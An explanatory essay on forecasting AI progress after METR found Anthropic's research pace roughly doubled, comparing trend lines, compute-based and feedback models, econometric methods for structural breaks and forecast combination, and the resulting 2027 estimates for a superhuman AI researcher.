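Anthropic placed its model Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend line on AECI, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the line. This looks like a single jump by one unusually strong model, though the public scores allow other readings.

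Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone can support this reading but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule it out. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. On that fit, Anthropic has still sped up, but a forecaster who extends the 1.9 would be treating part of a one-time jump as a lasting increase in the rate.

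The blogger nostalgebraist raised a stronger objection to crediting AI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continued after METR's report. The blogger argues that the 2024 break in the capabilities index came from OpenAI's models, because Anthropic's show no speed-up that year. Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and was about the same size, roughly a doubling. Few people credited the 2024 break to AI coding agents, which weren't good enough then. The blogger therefore suggests that the later break may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year late.

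This would also explain why METR's figure is lower when it includes all developers, since the earlier period already contains OpenAI's speed-up. The cause matters for forecasts because a method that arrives late raises the slope once, while a feedback loop can keep raising it. METR has seen evidence that could distinguish the two explanations, but most of it is redacted.

Adding companies' revenue together can make a trend appear to break. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual pace in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company had changed pace.

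### What the input data added

A trend in AECI scores can show that progress sped up but not why, and the reason determines whether the new rate will last. Because METR also had data on training compute, it could say with confidence that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. If it had, the new pace would have depended on Anthropic's ability to keep raising its spending even faster.

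Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same fact to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. If the rate of overall progress doubled while training compute kept growing at its old rate, all the extra growth must have come from better algorithms. She estimates that algorithmic progress ran about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's figure.

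Cotra gives labor and experiments equal weight in algorithmic progress, so quadrupling labor doubles progress. A two- to threefold gain then requires four to nine times as much effective labor. Because ideas also get harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She guesses that AI now multiplies effective labor about tenfold, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold, but people's estimates of their own speed-up are weak evidence.

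Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that this calculation holds research compute fixed, although a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a formula by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both inputs rose by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

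Whether to credit the extra experiments to AI is partly an accounting choice, since Anthropic would have had less reason to run them without AI. The distinction matters for a forecast because a cut in compute spending would remove the acceleration from the extra experiments but not the acceleration from labor.

Davidson separates the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Anyone who accepts that progress sped up has to raise their estimate for at least one link. A skeptic who doubts that AI added much labor must conclude that a given amount of research yields more progress than expected, as seems to have happened with reinforcement learning. A feedback model therefore makes it harder to dismiss a break in the trend without saying what caused it.

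A model can include the right mechanism and still get the timing wrong. The AI Futures Model includes this loop, yet even in its most aggressive version, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A model that projected only training compute would have predicted no acceleration.

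People inside Anthropic could see the break earlier than outsiders. In May 2026, seven months after METR's break date, Todd still judged it too early to tell whether AI progress had accelerated. In August Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of METR's estimate in November, 13 months after the break. That delay is within the 10 to 14 months in the detection example, though Anthropic's staff had far better data than the example assumes.

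### A slowdown in spending or compute

All three breaks were accelerations. A slowdown could happen if investors stop raising their spending, chips or power run short, or research yields less. A trend over time has no variable for any of these. A forecaster can widen its error band, as Farmer and Lafond do by estimating the band from technologies whose trends sometimes broke. The wider band allows for a slowdown but doesn't predict when or why it would happen. The forecaster can also change the trend's slope by hand, but choosing the year and the new slope requires a view about the inputs. Whitfill and colleagues did this explicitly when they moved the forecast date for one-month tasks from 2029 to 2033.

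Models that include compute can still disagree about how much a slowdown matters. Suppose compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year, as in Kwa's model, and its growth rate halves on a log scale, to 1.6-fold. With the middle values from his model (algorithms initially improving fivefold a year, staff doubling every year) and no further automation, effective compute would grow by these amounts over three years.

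| Treatment of the slowdown | Growth in compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend over time, no slowdown | 18-fold | 60-fold | About 1,050-fold |
| Separate inputs, algorithms unaffected | 4.2-fold | 60-fold | About 250-fold |
| Linked inputs, fewer experiments slow algorithms | 4.2-fold | 24-fold | About 100-fold |

If the linked version is right, the trend line is too high by a factor of ten. The version with separate inputs corrects for the smaller training runs but not for the experiments that researchers could no longer run, so it removes only about 0.6 of that full order of magnitude. The linked version relies on Kwa's guess that compute matters much more than labor in research. If AI labor can replace experiments, the true answer is closer to the middle row, or above it.

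Data on inputs can also give earlier warning. If compute growth halved and the horizon followed it, the doubling time would go from 3.6 months to about seven. This is the reverse of the change in the earlier detection problem, and it would again take roughly ten months of new models to detect. The change would appear sooner in spending figures, and the time companies need to turn new chips into finished models would add to the warning time.

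However, the forecaster has to track the right inputs. Besides the limit on scaling up reinforcement learning, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* considered the possibility that recent growth came mainly from more compute at run time, as the philosopher Toby Ord has argued. If so, progress would soon return to its earlier rate. Either slowdown could happen while total compute kept growing at its old pace, and a model that treats compute as a single input would miss it.

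According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This is some evidence against an early slowdown there, but the assessment covers only one company and one year, and it assumes that funding continues.

### Forecasting after a break

Economists have studied this problem for decades because recessions, oil shocks and policy changes break their models too. In *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), Michael Clements and David Hendry traced most serious forecast failures to shifts in an average level or growth rate. After such a shift, a model that pulls its forecasts back toward the old average keeps making errors in the same direction. A simpler method that starts from the latest values can beat it, even when the larger model describes the economy better.

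One remedy is to adjust a model's later forecasts for its latest error. If a model forecast a 16-hour horizon and METR measured 27, the forecaster would multiply all later forecasts by 1.7. This removes a lasting error in the level, but carries any noise in the latest measurement into every later forecast. If 27 hours was high because METR had changed its tasks, this would make the forecasts worse. The correction also leaves the growth rate unchanged, so a model whose rate is too low soon falls behind again.

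The forecaster can correct the growth rate by fitting the line only to recent data. In the earlier detection example, an estimate from six months of new models is about two and a half times as noisy as one from twelve. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, the range within one standard error after six months of data is 2.5 to 6.5 months. A forecaster who switches to the new data immediately may replace a rate that is too slow with one that is far too fast, as happened with OpenAI's first estimate of compute growth.

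Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann, in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007), showed that it can be best to keep some data from before a break, even when the date of the break is known. Old data bias the forecast toward the old rate, but they also reduce its variance. The best balance depends on the size of the break and how much new data there is. In the detection example, the expected squared error of the growth rate is smallest with about 54% of the weight on the new data after six months and 88% after a year. Calculating these weights requires the size of the break, which a forecaster doesn't know. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore also proposed averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths.

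Todd's early 2025 forecasts were close to this advice, giving the old rate about half the weight. They turned out too cautious, but that weighting was reasonable with only a few months of data on reasoning models.

METR's three estimates from January 2026 allow a small test of averaging. Each row projects one year ahead from the five-hour horizon of November 2025.

| Window | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
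|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours |
| Average of the three growth rates | 125 days | 38 hours |

METR measured 27 hours. The longest window's forecast was a third too low, and the shortest window's was more than three times too high. The average was 40% too high, slightly less accurate than the middle window's forecast but far more accurate than the shortest's. One year and one starting point are too little evidence to establish which method is best, and part of the shortest window's error may come from the change of tasks. But a forecaster in January 2026 had no way to know which window would be most accurate, and the average avoided the largest error.

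## Choosing between models and combining them

Averaging over windows helps a forecaster who has already decided to extend one series. The choice between extending a series and projecting its inputs depends mostly on the forecasting question.

### Matching the model to the question

A trend line is usually enough to forecast a score one year ahead, because the inputs have little time to depart from their trends. The recent trend also gave the best forecasts of time horizons in 2025 and 2026. METR's 27-hour time horizon in November 2026 would grow to about 270 hours in a year if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, and to about 90 hours if the doubling time went back to seven months. Averaging the two growth rates gives 155 hours. Anyone who publishes such a forecast has to state the task suite, the window, the starting value, the error band, and what will count as the outcome if METR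 has no tasks that long.

A trend line doesn't include compute, so it can't show the effect of a compute limit. The simplest model that can is by Whitfill and colleagues, and it assumes a fixed ratio between the growth rates of horizons and compute. Suppose compute growth had dropped from fourfold to twofold a year in November 2026. With the ratio of about 1 from the record up to 2025, horizons would double once a year and reach a working month in mid-2029. With a ratio based on the current tenfold growth in horizons, they would double about every seven months and reach a working month in June 2028. If AI labor is behind the recent speed-up, they may get there even sooner. A forecaster therefore has to state the new compute path, the ratio, and whether labor can make up for the experiments that the compute limit prevents.

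Forecasting the effect of a fall in investment takes one more step, because chips that a company has already bought keep running. Suppose a company has tripled its spending on chips every year while FLOP per dollar rose 1.4-fold a year. If it then halves its spending, its total compute still grows about 1.5-fold that year, compared with 4.2-fold if spending had tripled again. A model with separate terms for spending and hardware price can easily account for this. The forecaster has to state the spending path, the hardware trend, and how the company will divide its compute between training, experiments and customers.

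For a distant milestone, the forecaster needs a multi-input model, and probably a feedback model if AI is likely to change the speed of research before the milestone arrives. The forecast mainly needs to state the effective compute that the milestone requires, the strength of the feedback, the limits on each input and the full range of dates. Each step toward the milestone also needs its own evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's findings at Anthropic concern the automation of AI research and don't show how quickly an automated researcher could lead to AI that beats top experts in every field. That speed may depend on collecting data outside AI research.

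### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland and colleagues used both kinds of model to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | What it extends | Forecast | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research judgment | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |
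| Labor uplift | How many times faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 | Staff self-reports |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | A graph that Anthropic published |
| Uplift per index point | The extra research speed that comes with each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 | Self-reports, or an assumption about the past year |
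| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated inputs with feedback | February 2027 (median) | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

Two of the methods give two dates each. The date from research judgment depends on whether the forecaster allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The date from uplift per index point depends on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. If the staff reports that it was already useful then are accurate, the extrapolation reaches the milestone in December. If AI gave no meaningful help until later, the whole gain came within a year, so the line is steeper and reaches the milestone in July.

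None of the first three methods in the table lets automation speed up later progress, which biases their forecasts toward later dates. The self-reports bias forecasts toward earlier dates. If staff say AI makes them 12 times faster but it actually makes them three times faster, the gain over working without AI is 2 instead of 11, a difference of about 2.5 doublings. At the five-month doubling time that Kokotajlo assumed in August, the true date would be a year later than forecast.

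Another simple model, from Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year, and so a superhuman researcher sometime in 2027. It applies only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

#### How the filtering works

Lifland and colleagues didn't refit the AI Futures Model. They kept its parameter ranges and discarded the simulations that disagreed with METR.

1. They turned METR's judgment, a doubled pace with about 80% of the increase due to AI, into one number. On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7-fold.
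2. They took the simulations that the model produces when it draws each parameter from its existing range.
3. They kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% had reached that level, so fewer than 400 of every 10,000 would remain.
4. They read off when the superhuman researcher arrived in each remaining simulation. The median was February 2027.

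That is earlier than the research-judgment extrapolation for two reasons. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already matched the median human researcher's judgment in September 2026, which is a higher level than the simple method usually starts from. The simulations also let further automation speed up research.

Lifland and colleagues then also conditioned on AI speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, which made the forecast slower. The November condition fixes the size of the speed-up but not its growth rate. The model had treated 1.7-fold by November as very unlikely, so the simulations that reached it tended to have AI's contribution rising steeply. If the speed-up had been only 1.1-fold in May, the gain (the speed-up minus one) would have risen from 0.1 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 2.1 months, and the speed-up would reach fivefold about five months after November. With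 1.2-fold in May, the gain would double every 3.3 months, and the speed-up would reach fivefold about eight months after November.

The filter treats 1.7 as a known fact, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3-fold. As an invented example, suppose the August model gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 and 96% to one of 1.2, and METR's findings are ten times as likely if the truth is 1.7. The findings then raise the chance of 1.7 to 29%, whereas the filter in effect sets it to 100%. The 4% was probably a mistake, as Lifland and colleagues could reply, but that weakens the case for trusting the same model's account of 2027.

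Their own forecast was less extreme than the filtered model's. They all thought the superhuman researcher would likely arrive in 2027, whereas in August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agreed that timelines should shorten but warned that small changes in an accelerating trend can move the date dramatically.

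### How independent the dates are

Five methods mostly point to 2027, but nearly all their evidence comes from Anthropic, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. Without METR's estimate, the filtered model goes back to its August dates and the research-judgment line loses its recent slope. Without the staff reports, the mid-2028 and December 2027 dates disappear. The methods also share parameters, because Lifland and colleagues used the filtered model to decide which settings were plausible in the research-judgment extrapolation.

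Some forecasts that look separate rely on the same evidence. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. She thanked Greenblatt for help with the modeling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments.

Because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, outsiders have to test the estimate indirectly. Tadepalli returns to experiment compute as another possible cause of the speed-up. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. If Anthropic did double it, AI would account for a speed-up of at most about 1.6-fold, not twofold. Tadepalli notes that METR didn't rule out such an increase in compute.

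He also doubts the staff reports, which came from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he suspects that few of those researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and he estimates that the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies that frontier AI makes their work about 1.3 times faster and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times faster. AI's total help must be larger, because the comparison is with an older model rather than with no AI. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people struggle to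 give calibrated answers.

The other companies' data suggest slower progress, as Naam found with OpenAI's internal horizons. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's latest models have publicly caught up, but its results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. The short forecasts could still be right, because the milestone arrives when the leading company reaches it, and Anthropic may be that company. But a mistake about Anthropic would shift all the dates in the table in the same direction.

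### Combining forecasts

The economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969) that a weighted average of two forecasts of airline passenger numbers could have a smaller mean squared error than either one. If the two forecasts are unbiased, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors have correlation ρ, the best weight on forecast 1 is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

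Suppose one forecast is typically off by 6 months and the other by 12. If their errors are unrelated, the best combination gives the better forecast a weight of 0.8 and is typically off by 5.4 months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the better forecast gets all the weight, so combining them gains nothing.

In practice nobody knows σ₁, σ₂ or ρ. James Stock and Mark Watson found in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004) that the most successful combinations, such as the simple mean, depended least on how well each forecast had done recently. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis proposed in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009) that this happens because forecasters estimate the weights from short records, and the resulting errors can reduce accuracy more than the best weights would improve it. AI forecasters have only one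 or two scored forecasts for each method, so equal weights are the sensible default.

An equal-weighted average of the five methods in the table, using the midpoint where a method has two dates, is about October 2027. Its accuracy depends on how correlated the methods' errors are. If each method is typically off by a year and the errors are uncorrelated, the average is typically off by 5.4 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 11 months, and adding more methods with the same typical error and correlation can't reduce that below 10.7 months.

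Averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share, because the average lies between the lowest and the highest. Nearly every group that Todd scored underestimated AI progress, so pooling superforecasters, AI experts and the public would have produced another underestimate.

A better mixture includes evidence that could be wrong for different reasons. METR's trend reaches month-long tasks in about September 2027. If the 2.2-hour horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data kept doubling every five months, it would reach a month in about May 2029. The two series measure different kinds of work, and the 20-month gap between them is a better guide to the uncertainty than the near agreement among methods built on Anthropic's data.

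Averaging probabilities is better than averaging dates, because a model in which the milestone never arrives has no date to average. If one model gives the milestone a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 30%, their average is 50%.

### What to record now

- **The outcome and its version.** Name the benchmark or task suite and what replaces it if it changes, as METR's did in January 2026.
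- **Who decides.** No company is likely to fire its researchers to test the definition of a superhuman one, so name a judge or a measurable substitute.
- **Probabilities for fixed dates.** Give the chance of arrival by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030 as well as the median.
- **Each input, year by year.** Write down projected spending, FLOP per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and staff, so that a later reader can find which one was wrong.
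- **The frozen model.** Save the code, the parameter ranges, the data and the date, and label any later adjustment as a new forecast.
- **A plain trend for the same outcome.** It shows whether the extra inputs improved the forecast.
- **The evidence it shares with other forecasts.** List the measurements whose failure would move them all.
- **The conditions.** State whether the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown and what would void it. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly shape how AI develops.
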